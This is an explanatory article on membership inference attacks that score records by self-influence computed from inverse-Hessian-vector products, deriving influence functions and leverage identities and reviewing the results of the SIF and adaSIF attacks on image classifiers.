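# Inverse-Hessian-vector-product scores for membership inference: self-influence and how the score is computed

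## What do membership inference and influence functions measure?

Membership inference is the task of deciding whether a given record was in a machine-learning model's training set. The record might be a labelled photograph, a sentence or one patient's row in a hospital table. Records in the training set are called members, and all others are non-members. The person running the test has the complete record and some form of access to the trained model.

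Influence functions, which come from statistics, estimate how a fitted model would change if one record were given slightly more or less weight. Some membership tests use the same calculation. They take the record's gradient, a vector that describes how the loss on that record changes with the model's parameters, and multiply it by the inverse of the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the loss over all the training data curves as those parameters change. The tests then turn this inverse-Hessian-vector product, or iHVP, into a membership score.

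### Why membership matters

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces membership inference to work by Homer and colleagues on statistics computed from genomic data. Cohen and Giryes (2022), in *Membership Inference Attack Using Self Influence Functions*, give another medical example. They imagine a model trained on HIV patients' blood tests to predict how those patients will react to a coronavirus vaccine. Someone who obtains one patient's blood readings cannot tell from them that the patient has HIV. But if they learn that the record was in the training set, they know the patient has HIV, because everyone in that set does. A health insurer could then raise the patient's premium.

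Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024) acknowledge in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?* that membership alone is usually not a serious privacy risk. Auditors still test for it as a proxy for worse leaks because it is simple to define and fairly easy to measure. The European Data Protection Board (2024) also lists membership inference among the vulnerabilities relevant to whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. It concluded that such a model does not automatically count as anonymous and that authorities must judge each case.

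Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) dispute the proxy in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, arguing that the threat is weak under realistic conditions. They argue, among other things, that an attacker can infer a person's hidden attribute with certainty only if the training data cover the whole population, in which case everyone is a member and there is nothing to infer. This argument is weaker in the HIV example, where everyone in the training set has the diagnosis and the danger depends mainly on how often the membership test is right.

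### The membership game

To make "how often" precise, researchers describe membership inference as a game between a challenger and an adversary. Yeom and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, gave an early formal version. In the form that Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, use, it runs as follows:

1. The challenger draws a training set from some distribution of records and trains a model on it.
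2. The challenger flips a coin. On one side, the challenger picks a record at random from the training set. On the other, the challenger draws a fresh record from the same distribution, one that is not in the training set.
3. The challenger hands the record, with its correct label, to the adversary.
4. The adversary, who can query the model and draw further records from the distribution, guesses which way the coin fell.

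An adversary who guesses blindly wins the membership inference game half the time. Salem and colleagues (2022) point out in *SoK: Let the Privacy Games Begin!* that any advantage over that baseline is leakage. Because members and non-members come from the same distribution, the adversary cannot win by noticing that a record looks out of place.

The rules don't specify how much of the model the adversary can see. With black-box access, the adversary can only submit inputs and read outputs. White-box access also lets the adversary read the parameters and compute gradients. Cohen and Giryes include knowledge of the architecture, the training process and the distribution of the training data in white-box access. Any test built on an iHVP needs white-box access, because both the gradient and the Hessian are derivatives with respect to the parameters. An auditor working with the developer may have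 this access, and anyone who downloads a model with published weights has it.

### The loss test and reference models

The simplest test uses only the loss, which measures how far the model's prediction is from the correct answer. For a classifier, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct label. Training lowers the loss on members, so a low loss is some evidence of membership. Yeom and colleagues classify an example as a member if its loss is below a threshold, such as the average training loss.

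Using the same loss threshold for every record is a problem because some records are easier to predict than others. A clear photograph of a common object gets a low loss whether or not the model trained on it, while a strange photograph may keep a fairly high loss even if the model trained on it. Aerni and colleagues (2024) note in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* that calibrating the threshold to each record greatly improves the test.

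Reference models, also called shadow models, provide that calibration. The adversary trains extra models on random subsets of similar data, so that some are trained on the record and others are not. The best-known test of this kind is the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), introduced by Carlini and colleagues. For each reference model, LiRA converts the probability p assigned to the correct label to log(p/(1−p)), because the converted values roughly follow a normal distribution. It fits one normal distribution to the values from models trained on the record and another to the values from the rest. The score is the likelihood of the target model's value under the first distribution divided by its likelihood under the second. An offline version takes less compute. It uses only models that were not trained on the record, and measures how unusually confident the target model is compared with them.

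To run LiRA, Carlini and colleagues trained 256 reference models for most of their datasets. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) say LiRA remains the benchmark for testers who can train that many, but they found it considerably weaker against models trained with ordinary precautions against overfitting. They also found that the records it flagged at very low error rates changed a good deal between training runs.

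### Measuring success

Balanced accuracy is the share of correct guesses when half the records are members, so random guessing scores 50% on average. It depends on the threshold the tester chooses. Researchers describe a test at every threshold by plotting its true-positive rate (TPR), the share of members it flags, against its false-positive rate (FPR), the share of non-members it flags. The area under this curve (AUC) equals the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member.

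Both figures are averages, so they can be the same for attacks that pose very different risks. Carlini and colleagues illustrate this with two hypothetical attacks. Attack A identifies a known 0.1% of users perfectly and guesses at random for the rest. Attack B is right 50.05% of the time for every user. Both have a balanced accuracy of 50.05%, but A exposes some people completely, while B is useless. Carlini and colleagues recommend measuring the TPR at a fixed low FPR instead, such as 0.1% or 0.001%. At 0.1%, the tester sets the threshold so that the attack wrongly flags only one non-member in a thousand, then measures the share of members it catches.

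The loss test does badly on this measure. It can rule out membership but can hardly ever confirm it. Carlini and colleagues ran the test on an image classifier trained on half of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Its balanced accuracy was about 60%, but among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where the test is most confident of membership, it was right only 48% of the time. Among the 1% with the highest loss, its guess of "non-member" was always right.

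The table gives results from the same work on CIFAR-10 and the harder CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. It includes an older test by Long and colleagues that makes confident guesses only about unusual records.

| Test | Balanced accuracy, CIFAR-10 | TPR at 0.1% FPR, CIFAR-10 | Balanced accuracy, CIFAR-100 | TPR at 0.1% FPR, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss test | 59.4% | 0.0% | 78.0% | 0.0% |
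| Long and colleagues | 53.5% | 2.2% | 54.5% | 4.7% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% | 82.6% | 27.6% |

Long and colleagues' test has by far the lowest balanced accuracy of the three, but it identifies members with some confidence, which the loss test does not.

A low FPR does not by itself make a positive result trustworthy. That also depends on how common members are among the records under test. If a share π of them are members, the fraction of flagged records that really are members is

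π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR).

With LiRA's CIFAR-10 figures, this comes to about 99% when half the records are members, 90% when one in ten is, and 46% when one in a hundred is. Jebreel and colleagues call an attack reliable only if it reaches at least 95% at a membership rate of one in ten, so LiRA's 90% falls slightly short.

The TPR at a low FPR can also understate the risk to individual records, since it is normally pooled over many of them. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) cites a case from Aerni and colleagues in which the average TPR at 0.1% FPR was 4%, while for a single record it reached 99.9%. An auditor interested in individual people therefore needs a figure for each record. LiRA requires training many models to provide one, while influence functions offer an estimate from a single model.

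### The gradient and the Hessian

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. For one record, the gradient g lists how fast the loss on that record rises as each parameter increases. Moving the parameters in the opposite direction, −g, lowers that record's loss fastest. When training ends at a minimum, the gradients of the training records average to zero, but any single one may still be large because the others cancel it.

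The Hessian H holds the second derivatives of the average training loss. It describes curvature, meaning how quickly the slope changes as the parameters move. The training loss is like a valley with the finished model at the bottom. In some directions the walls are steep, and a small step raises the average loss sharply. Other directions are nearly flat, so the parameters can move a long way without raising the average loss much. Multiplying a gradient by H⁻¹ divides its component along each principal direction of the valley by the curvature in that direction. This enlarges components along flat directions, where the rest of the data constrain the parameters only weakly.

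### Deriving the influence function

Influence functions come from robust statistics, where Frank Hampel developed the influence curve around 1970 to study how far one odd observation can shift an estimate. Cook and Weisberg turned it into a diagnostic for regression in the early 1980s, using it on datasets as small as 24 records. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought it to neural networks, and the derivation below follows that paper's set-up.

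Write L(z, θ) for the loss of record z under parameters θ, and R(θ) for the average loss over the n training records. Suppose that training has found the parameters θ̂ at which R is lowest, so that ∇R(θ̂) = 0. Now give record z a little extra weight ε. The objective becomes R(θ) + εL(z, θ), and its minimum moves to a new point θ̂(ε). The gradient of the new objective must vanish there:

∇R(θ̂(ε)) + ε∇L(z, θ̂(ε)) = 0.

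This equation holds for every small ε, so the derivative of its left-hand side with respect to ε is also zero:

∇²R(θ̂(ε))·dθ̂/dε + ∇L(z, θ̂(ε)) + ε∇²L(z, θ̂(ε))·dθ̂/dε = 0.

At ε = 0 the last term disappears. The matrix in front of the first term is then the Hessian H, and the middle term is the record's gradient g. What remains is H·dθ̂/dε + g = 0, and therefore

dθ̂/dε = −H⁻¹g.

This is the influence of record z on the parameters. Each training record has weight 1/n in the average, so deleting z amounts to setting ε = −1/n, which shifts the parameters by roughly (1/n)H⁻¹g. This estimate does not require retraining the model.

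The effect on predictions follows from the chain rule. If a test record has gradient g_test, extra weight on z changes its loss at the rate

dL(z_test, θ̂(ε))/dε = −g_test·H⁻¹g.

Self-influence is the case where the test record is z itself, so the rate becomes −g·H⁻¹g. At a minimum with an invertible Hessian, all the curvatures are positive, so the rate is never above zero, which means that giving a record more weight cannot raise its own loss. Koh and Liang keep the minus sign, as do Cohen and Giryes, but *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé, 2026) drops it. Below, self-influence means g·H⁻¹g, without the minus sign, so a larger value means that a record has more effect on its own loss.

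A one-parameter model shows the size of the error. Let the records be the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, and let the loss be ½(z − θ)². The best θ is the mean, 4, and H is 1. For the record 10, the gradient is −6 and the self-influence is 36. The formula predicts that deleting this record will move θ by −6/5, to 2.8, and raise the loss on it by 36/5, or 7.2. The mean actually falls to 2.5, and the loss rises by about 10.1. For the record 4, which equals the mean, the formula predicts no change and none occurs. The error shrinks as the dataset grows. For a record 6 away from the mean of a hundred numbers, the predicted rise is 0.36 and the true rise is 0.365.

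Koh and Liang used self-influence for a different problem, finding wrong labels. They flipped the labels of a random 10% of the emails in a spam dataset, then simulated a person checking emails in order of self-influence. This repaired the data faster than checking the emails with the highest loss first.

### What the derivation assumes

The argument holds only if the training loss is smooth, the parameters are at a minimum of it, and H is invertible. Logistic regression with a small penalty on large parameters meets these conditions. When Koh and Liang removed handwritten digits one at a time from such a model's training set and retrained it each time, the actual changes in test loss closely matched the predicted ones.

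Neural networks generally violate the assumptions behind influence functions. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) notes that training may stop before it has fully converged and that the Hessian may have no inverse, which practitioners address by adding a positive constant to its eigenvalues. Koh and Liang tried this fix on a small convolutional network that had not converged. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was still 0.86, but the test covered only the hundred most influential records and the network had just 2,616 parameters, so the result is weak evidence about large models.

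Where the approximation holds, it connects influence functions to the membership game. LiRA compares a record's loss under models trained on it with its loss under models trained without it. Self-influence divided by n estimates this difference from a single model. Dorseuil and colleagues use self-influence this way, and their score already includes the factor 1/n because they sum the Hessian over the records instead of averaging it. The formula does not require z to be in the training set. For a member, it estimates how much the loss on z would rise if the model had been trained without z, and for a non-member, how much the loss would fall if z had been included.

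## Why does a record score differently once the model has trained on it?

Self-influence can be computed for any record, so it can only serve as a membership test if training on a record changes its score. Training fits the model more closely to the record, which shrinks the record's gradient. It also adds the record's own curvature to the Hessian, which makes the inverse smaller in the record's direction. Both effects lower the score, so a low self-influence is evidence of membership. In linear regression, the size of each effect has an exact formula.

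### Leverage and the leave-one-out residual

A linear regression predicts x·θ̂ for a record with features x and target y, and misses by the residual e = y − x·θ̂. Let X be the matrix whose rows are the training records' features. The least-squares prediction for a training record is a weighted sum of all the training targets, and the weight on the record's own target is

h = x·(XᵀX)⁻¹x.

This number is the record's leverage. Raising the record's target by one unit and refitting the model would raise the prediction for that record by h. Leverage lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the features, not the targets. Records with unusual features have higher leverage. As Dorseuil and colleagues note, a record whose features are orthogonal to those of every other record has h = 1, because no other record constrains its prediction. The leverages of all n training records add up to the number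 of parameters p, so the average is p/n.

Now fit the model without the record and call its new residual e₋ᵢ, the leave-one-out residual. Suppose for a moment that the record's target were exactly what this model predicts. Adding the record would then change nothing, since the fit already passes through it. The real target differs from that prediction by e₋ᵢ, and each unit of difference moves the prediction by h. Training on the record therefore closes a share h of the gap and leaves

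e = (1 − h)e₋ᵢ.

In the earlier example (1, 2, 3, 4 and 10), the model predicts only a mean, so each of the five records has a leverage of 1/5. The record 10 is 7.5 away from the mean of the other four and 6 away from the mean of all five, and 6 is (1 − 1/5) × 7.5.

*On the Trade-Off between Actionable Explanations and the Right to be Forgotten* (2022) quotes an equivalent of this identity that Miller published in 1974, for the parameters instead of the residual. Deleting the record shifts the parameters by (XᵀX)⁻¹x·e/(1 − h), up to sign. The influence function omits the division by 1 − h, so it underestimates the shift, badly when leverage is high.

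### The same record, in and out

The scores below follow two conventions of Dorseuil and colleagues. The loss is e², without the ½ of the earlier example, and the Hessian is summed, so each score already includes the factor 1/n. The record's gradient is then −2ex and the Hessian is 2XᵀX. For a member, g·H⁻¹g comes to

2e²h.

For a non-member, the residual is e₋ᵢ and the Hessian lacks the record's own contribution, 2xxᵀ. The Sherman–Morrison formula, which gives the inverse of a matrix after a change of this simple kind, turns the leverage term from h into h/(1 − h). The non-member's score is therefore

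2e₋ᵢ²·h/(1 − h).

If a model trained on a record with h = 0.2 and a leave-one-out residual of 1, the record's residual is 0.8 and its self-influence is 2 × 0.64 × 0.2 = 0.256. If the model did not train on the record, the residual is 1, the leverage term is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and the self-influence is 2 × 1 × 0.25 = 0.5, about twice as high.

Dividing the first formula by the second gives the general rule. A record's score as a member is (1 − h)³ times its score as a non-member, with the other training records held fixed. Two of the three factors come from the residual, which enters the score squared, and the third comes from the added curvature. This ratio is derived here from the standard identities above. (With an averaged Hessian there is an extra factor of n/(n − 1), which matters only for tiny datasets.)

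Training on the record lowers its loss from 1 to 0.64, and self-influence estimates this drop of 0.36. The estimate is too low (0.256) when computed from the model trained with the record and too high (0.5) when computed from the model trained without it. The true drop is the same whichever model one starts from, so an exact calculation would give 0.36 both times and could not be used to infer membership. In linear regression, the membership signal in the raw score therefore comes entirely from the influence function's approximation error.

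Better estimates of the gap contain less of this signal. Dorseuil and colleagues also use a Newton step, which moves to the minimum of a quadratic approximation to the loss on the remaining records. For a member, this divides the score by 1 − h, giving 0.32 in the example. Their corresponding correction for non-members gives 0.4. The ratio between the two is 0.8, compared with 0.512 for the raw score. The corrected score is better for an auditor who wants to know how exposed a record is, but the correction removes part of the difference that a membership test would detect.

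*The Memory Perturbation Equation* (Nickl, Xu and colleagues, 2023) interprets the same algebra in Bayesian terms. The term h/(1 − h) is the variance of the prediction made without the record, which measures how uncertain that prediction is. Deleting a record moves its prediction by the residual times this variance, or 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 in the example, so the most influential records combine a large residual with an uncertain prediction. The result stays exact under a ridge penalty, which discourages large parameters, if the Hessian includes the penalty.

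### How large the difference is

With 100 parameters and 10,000 records, the average leverage is 0.01 and the ratio is about 0.97. This 3% effect is much smaller than ordinary differences between records. For example, two non-members with equal leverage and residuals of 1 and 2 have scores that differ by a factor of four.

The table below shows how quickly the signal grows with leverage. It gives the chance that a random member scores lower than a random non-member, where 50% is no better than guessing. The calculation assumes that every record has the same leverage and that leave-one-out residuals are independent draws from one normal distribution centred on zero.

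| Leverage h | Member's score ÷ non-member's score | Chance that the member is lower, self-influence | Chance that the member is lower, loss alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.970 | 50.5% | 50.3% |
| 0.2 | 0.512 | 60.5% | 57.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 78.4% | 70.5% |
| 0.9 | 0.001 | 98.0% | 93.7% |

Self-influence does a little better than the loss in every row because the curvature gives it a third factor of 1 − h, while the loss has only two. However, equal leverages are a favorable assumption that real datasets don't satisfy.

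Dorseuil and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about size in a different way. They fix one record, draw all the others at random from a Gaussian model, and calculate how much, on average, training on the fixed record lowers its loss. To first order, the reduction is 2ε²h̄/(n − p), where ε is the record's distance from the true relationship between features and target, and h̄ measures how unusual its features are in the population. The effect on any one record shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n as the dataset grows.

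High leverage is normal once a model has nearly as many parameters as records. In *Rescaled Influence Functions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) tested how this affects influence predictions for logistic regressions on images, text and audio. They removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training records, refitted each model and compared the actual changes with the predictions. Influence functions typically underestimated the effect, while the version with the 1 − h correction stayed close to it. On a set of film reviews with 512 features, the two versions agreed when records far outnumbered features and diverged as the researchers used fewer records.

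As h approaches 1, a member's residual and self-influence both approach zero. This happens in heavily overfitted models, but a member's loss is then almost zero as well. Tan, Mason and colleagues (2022) point out in *Parameters or Privacy* that when a model fits its training data exactly, anyone who can see the loss can identify members perfectly by picking the records with zero loss. They therefore studied an adversary who sees only the prediction and not the correct answer. For linear regression on Gaussian data, even this adversary's success approaches certainty as parameters come to vastly outnumber records. An inverse Hessian is hardly necessary in that setting, and XᵀX has no inverse when there are more parameters than records.

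### A loss part and a geometric part

The linear-regression score is the product of 2e², which depends only on the loss, and a factor that depends only on where the record's features lie relative to the training data. The score for binary logistic regression, which predicts the probability p̂ that a record belongs to the first of two classes, splits in a similar way.

Let ℓ be the record's loss. The model then gives the correct label a probability of e^(−ℓ) and misses it by 1 − e^(−ℓ). The gradient is the features x times this miss, up to sign. The summed Hessian is XᵀWX, where W is a diagonal matrix holding p̂(1 − p̂) for each training record. The score is therefore

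(1 − e^(−ℓ))² × x·(XᵀWX)⁻¹x.

The first factor is 0.0001 when the model gives the correct label a probability of 99%, 0.01 at 90%, 0.25 at 50% and 0.81 at 10%. It never exceeds 1, so a confident mistake cannot raise the score without limit, as it can under squared loss. The second factor is the geometric one. Dorseuil and colleagues, like Rubinstein and Hopkins, multiply it by the record's own p̂(1 − p̂) to turn it into a leverage. *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (Li, Li and Chen, 2025) uses "self-influence" for a geometric term of this kind alone, without the loss.

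The split is less clean than in linear regression, because W depends on the model's predictions. Suppose a model moves from 50% to 99% confidence in the correct label on every training record. Each entry of W falls from 0.25 to about 0.01, so the geometric factor rises about 25-fold. The loss factor falls 2,500-fold, so the score becomes about a hundred times smaller. The (1 − h)³ rule is also only approximate here, because adding a record moves the parameters, which changes the predictions and therefore the curvature contributed by all the other records. The approximation is probably good in ordinary cases. Rubinstein and Hopkins credit Daryl Pregibon with observing in 1981 that a single Newton step is remarkably accurate for leaving one record out of a logistic regression.

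The inverse Hessian can improve on the loss only if the geometric factor is related to membership. If the factor is the same for every record, a threshold on the score is equivalent to a threshold on the loss. If it varies but is unrelated to membership, it multiplies the loss signal by noise, and the score can then be worse than the loss alone. For example, the earlier linear-regression member with h = 0.2 has a loss of 0.64 and a score of 0.256. A non-member from a crowded part of the data, with a residual of 1 and a leverage term of 0.01, has a loss of 1 and a score of 0.02. The loss correctly ranks the member below the non-member, but self-influence ranks it above.

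Geometry indicates how far training on a record should have lowered its loss. In a Gaussian model with many more records than parameters, Dorseuil and colleagues derive the best loss-based membership test for a single known record. The test applies a separate loss threshold to each record and is more powerful for records with unusual features. Multiplying the loss by the geometric factor and applying one threshold to all records instead penalises members with unusual features, even though training has lowered their loss the most.

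With more than two classes, the logistic score no longer separates into two numbers. Dorseuil and colleagues show that the geometric factor becomes a matrix with a row and a column for each class, and the pattern of errors across classes determines how much the matrix contributes to the score. For regression with several outputs, the score keeps its simple form, 2h times the sum of the squared residuals.

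### Deep networks

Part of this account extends exactly to neural networks under restrictive conditions. In *Generalization Through The Lens Of Leave-One-Out Error*, Bachmann, Hofmann and Lucchi (2022) prove a version of the residual identity for kernel regression, which predicts from a fixed measure of similarity between records, with squared loss. Very wide networks trained with small learning rates behave almost like kernel regression, so the identity holds for them too, with a kernel version of leverage in place of h. One can also treat the last layer of a classifier as a logistic regression on the features that the earlier layers produce. The formulas then apply to that layer only if the features are held fixed, but in most networks the earlier layers have also trained on the record.

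This explanation applies to an ordinary network only by analogy. By the chain rule, a record's gradient still combines the error at the output with the sensitivity of the output to the parameters, and training on the record still tends to reduce the error. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) describes the resulting "low-loss penalty": records that the model predicts confidently have small gradients and so look uninfluential. In *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) found that loss and gradient size are so closely related that one can often be used in place of the other.

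The geometric part may be largely redundant too. Dorseuil and colleagues trained image classifiers on a hundred classes of ImageNet, and some fit nearly every training image. Leverage and loss ranked the images very similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for a smaller network on CIFAR-100. The researchers suggest that the two measures contain the same information about vulnerability when a model fits its training data almost perfectly.

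The curvature argument is the weakest part of the analogy. In linear regression, adding a record can only increase the summed curvature. In logistic regression, the record's own contribution is never negative, but the shift in the parameters can reduce what the other records contribute. In a deep network, even the record's own second derivatives can be negative in some directions, so its presence may flatten the training loss there. There is also no stable leave-one-out model to compare with. Li and colleagues explain that a small change in the data can send training into a different minimum, which no calculation around the old minimum can predict. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) adds that the outcome of leave-one-out retraining depends heavily on the randomness of training itself. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae and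 colleagues, 2022) compared influence estimates for neural networks with actual retraining and found that they often matched poorly. The estimates were much closer to a different quantity, which is roughly how the trained network would change if it were adjusted to raise its loss on the record while keeping its other predictions and its parameters close to where they were.

One can still compute the score on a trained network and check whether members and non-members differ. Cohen and Giryes did this for image classifiers and found that members' scores clustered near zero, while non-members' scores were widely spread. One would expect this pattern from the linear case at high leverage, but near-zero losses on the training images could also produce it, regardless of the Hessian.

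## How does the self-influence attack decide who is a member, and how well does it work?

Cohen and Giryes used this difference in scores to build SIF, an attack with a yes-or-no output. SIF classifies a record as a member if its self-influence lies within a fixed interval around zero and the model predicts its label correctly. In their experiments, the attack did very well against heavily overfitted image classifiers. Other researchers later got results close to guessing when they re-ran it on different models or measured it at very low false-positive rates.

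### From influence on others to self-influence

Cohen and Giryes first considered measuring an image's influence on other images with the same label. A training image should affect the model's loss on those images, while an image the model never trained on cannot. The test would involve collecting known non-members with that label, computing the image's influence on each of them and inspecting the values. They judged this too slow and computed only the image's influence on itself.

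This saves less computation than it seems to, because one iHVP is enough for the whole comparison. Once H⁻¹g has been computed for an image, finding its influence on any other image takes only that image's gradient and a dot product. A more serious problem is that the formula g_test·H⁻¹g gives the same number when the two images are swapped, so it cannot express the idea that members influence non-members but not the reverse. The original idea also suggests that members should have large influence, whereas SIF treats small self-influence as a sign of membership. The linear-regression argument, in which training on a record shrinks its gradient, explains the attack better than the original idea does.

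### Estimating the score

A deep network has millions of parameters, so its Hessian H is too large to compute and invert. Cohen and Giryes use a stochastic estimate of H⁻¹g, where g is the gradient, which Koh and Liang had applied to influence functions. The estimate starts as g, and each step corrects it using the curvature at one sampled record. The self-influence is the dot product of the final estimate with g.

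SIF runs this estimate for only one iteration, on the grounds that it concerns a single record. *LeakBoost* (2026), which uses SIF as a baseline for a newer attack, also sets the depth of the recursion to one. One step does not get far towards an inverse. If the Hessian is scaled so that its eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1, the first step turns g into 2g − Hg. The score is then

2g·g − g·Hg,

which always lies between one and two times the squared length of the gradient. A true inverse could enlarge the gradient's component along a nearly flat direction a thousandfold, while this step can at most double it. SIF's published results may therefore say more about the size of the gradient than about the inverse Hessian.

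### Fitting the interval

With an exact Hessian at a minimum, self-influence is never negative, so a single upper threshold would be enough. Estimates for deep networks can fall below zero, and SIF uses a lower threshold τ₁ and an upper threshold τ₂. To set them, the tester needs some records whose membership is already known. The procedure is as follows:

1. Compute the self-influence of each of these records and note whether the model predicts its label correctly.
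2. Find the lowest and highest scores among the members.
3. Take 1,000 evenly spaced candidates for τ₁ around the lowest score and 1,000 for τ₂ around the highest. Each set of candidates covers a stretch as wide as the members' whole range.
4. Try all one million pairs. For each pair, call a record a member if its score lies between the thresholds and the model predicts its label correctly. Keep the pair with the highest balanced accuracy.

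The tester then applies the same two thresholds to new records. Cohen and Giryes used half of each training set to fit the thresholds and the other half to test the attack, with equal numbers of non-members. In their 2024 version, they report that fitting on only ten records lowers performance slightly. The attack therefore needs few labelled examples, but an outsider may not have any.

The label rule is an older test in its own right. Yeom and colleagues proposed calling a record a member whenever the model classifies it correctly, and Cohen and Giryes call this the Gap attack. Its balanced accuracy is

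½ + ½(training accuracy − test accuracy).

The Gap attack has a balanced accuracy of 62% on a network that correctly classifies all its training images and 76% of new images. Since SIF includes the Gap attack's rule, the Gap attack is a baseline for measuring what the interval adds.

### Results on overfitted classifiers

Cohen and Giryes attacked three network designs, ResNet18, AlexNet and DenseNet, trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The training sets had 100, 1,000, 5,000, 10,000, 15,000, 20,000 or 25,000 images. They left out the 100-image size for Tiny ImageNet because it would have had fewer images than classes. Training lasted up to 400 passes over the data, and every ResNet18 ended up classifying at least 99.6% of its training images correctly. Accuracy on new images was much lower, especially for the small training sets.

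Members' scores clustered near zero for the ResNet18s trained on 25,000 images from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, while non-members' scores could be very large, whether positive or negative.

The table compares SIF with three other attacks on ResNet18: the Gap attack, a black-box attack from a software library, and a boundary-distance attack, which measures how much an image must change before the model predicts a different label. The attack columns give balanced accuracy.

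| Dataset | Training images | Model's test accuracy | Gap | Black-box | Boundary distance | SIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 19.5% | 89.0% | 54.0% | 95.0% | 99.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 56.9% | 70.7% | 83.3% | 84.9% | 90.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 25,000 | 76.3% | 61.6% | 78.9% | 76.4% | 77.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 3.4% | 100% | 46.0% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | 5,000 | 22.8% | 88.2% | 96.7% | 96.3% | 99.0% |
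| CIFAR-100 | 25,000 | 47.9% | 76.2% | 92.7% | 88.8% | 94.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1,000 | 2.9% | 97.9% | 92.9% | 98.4% | 98.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 5,000 | 8.5% | 95.3% | 97.8% | 98.8% | 99.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 25,000 | 25.1% | 87.7% | 97.8% | 97.1% | 96.4% |

SIF has the highest balanced accuracy in most rows, but its lead is smallest on the most useful models. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy falls from 99.0% with 100 training images to 77.7% with 25,000, slightly below the black-box attack. The 99.0% reflects one mistake in a test on 50 members and 50 non-members. On CIFAR-100 with 100 images, the label rule alone reaches 100%.

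The interval rejects non-members that the label rule misses. For the CIFAR-10 model trained on 25,000 images, the label rule alone rejects 23.1% of non-members, while SIF rejects 55.3% without rejecting any members. The interval therefore rejects about 42% of the non-members that the model classifies correctly. On CIFAR-100, the figure is about 79%.

With these thresholds, SIF is much better at ruling out membership than at confirming it. Cohen and Giryes stress that it recognises almost every member and call it very reliable for detecting training records, but it also flags 44.7% of non-members on CIFAR-10 at the largest size. If one record in ten were a member, only about 20% of the records SIF flagged there would be members. On CIFAR-100 the figure would be about 53%.

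On AlexNet and DenseNet, SIF mostly did about as well as the best of the other attacks, and it set a new best result for CIFAR-10 on DenseNet. Some of these networks fit their training data poorly. An AlexNet trained on 25,000 Tiny ImageNet images classified only 22% of them correctly, so the label rule alone would reject 78% of members and limit balanced accuracy to about 61%, whatever interval was chosen.

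### Data augmentation and adaSIF

Image classifiers usually train on randomly altered copies of each picture, a practice called data augmentation. Cohen and Giryes trained a second set of networks this way, using random cropping and horizontal flipping. These networks may have trained on shifted or mirrored versions of a picture rather than the exact version being tested. Members' scores spread over a wider range, so the interval must also be wider, and more non-members fall inside it. In most cases, one of the other attacks did better than plain SIF.

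Their adapted version, adaSIF, applies the same kinds of alteration to the record under test. It averages the gradient over 128 altered copies, also estimates the iHVP from altered copies, and takes the dot product of the two. Cohen and Giryes report that this brings members' scores back into a narrow range around zero. Because adaSIF estimates curvature from copies of the record instead of a sample of the training data, it departs further from the self-influence formula.

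A simpler version of adaSIF computes SIF separately for eight altered copies and averages the scores, whereas adaSIF averages the gradients first, which lets components that differ from copy to copy cancel out. The two performed similarly. On ResNet18s trained with augmentation on 25,000 images, adaSIF's balanced accuracy was 66.2% for CIFAR-10, 89.8% for CIFAR-100 and 96.4% for Tiny ImageNet, compared with 66.7%, 88.4% and 95.9% for the simpler version. Repeating adaSIF's iHVP estimate eight times instead of once also made little difference, except for some improvement on CIFAR-10.

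Augmentation still protected the CIFAR-10 model considerably. Its test accuracy rose from 76.3% to 90.3%, while the balanced accuracy of the self-influence attack fell from 77.7% with SIF to 66.2% with adaSIF. AdaSIF correctly flagged 98.2% of members but also flagged 65.8% of non-members as members.

Cohen and Giryes also compared adaSIF with an earlier white-box attack by Nasr and colleagues, which trains a neural network on the target's activations and gradients. Both teams attacked the same pre-trained AlexNet and DenseNet for CIFAR-100. adaSIF scored 0.06 and 0.44 percentage points higher, practically a tie, although it fits only two thresholds instead of a whole network. It scored about five points higher on ResNet110, but Cohen and Giryes had to train their own copy, which was more overfitted than the one Nasr and colleagues attacked.

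### Retests on other models and at low error rates

Suri and colleagues re-ran SIF as a baseline for their own attack. They used the exact Hessian, dropped the label rule because they considered it error-prone, and ranked records by the raw self-influence score instead of fitting an interval. They attacked three small models: a two-layer network for shopping records (Purchase-100), a linear model that separates odd from even handwritten digits (MNIST-Odd), and a two-layer network for pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST). SIF's AUCs were 0.531, 0.500 and 0.507, the same as the loss test's to three decimal places. At a false-positive rate of 1%, SIF caught about 1% of members, the same as random guessing.

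LiRA reached AUCs of 0.644, 0.568 and 0.578 on the same models, so they leaked some membership information that SIF did not detect. This is unsurprising for the digit model, given the linear-regression formulas. The model has fewer than 800 parameters and tens of thousands of training images, so the average leverage is only a few per cent and training on a record barely changes its score.

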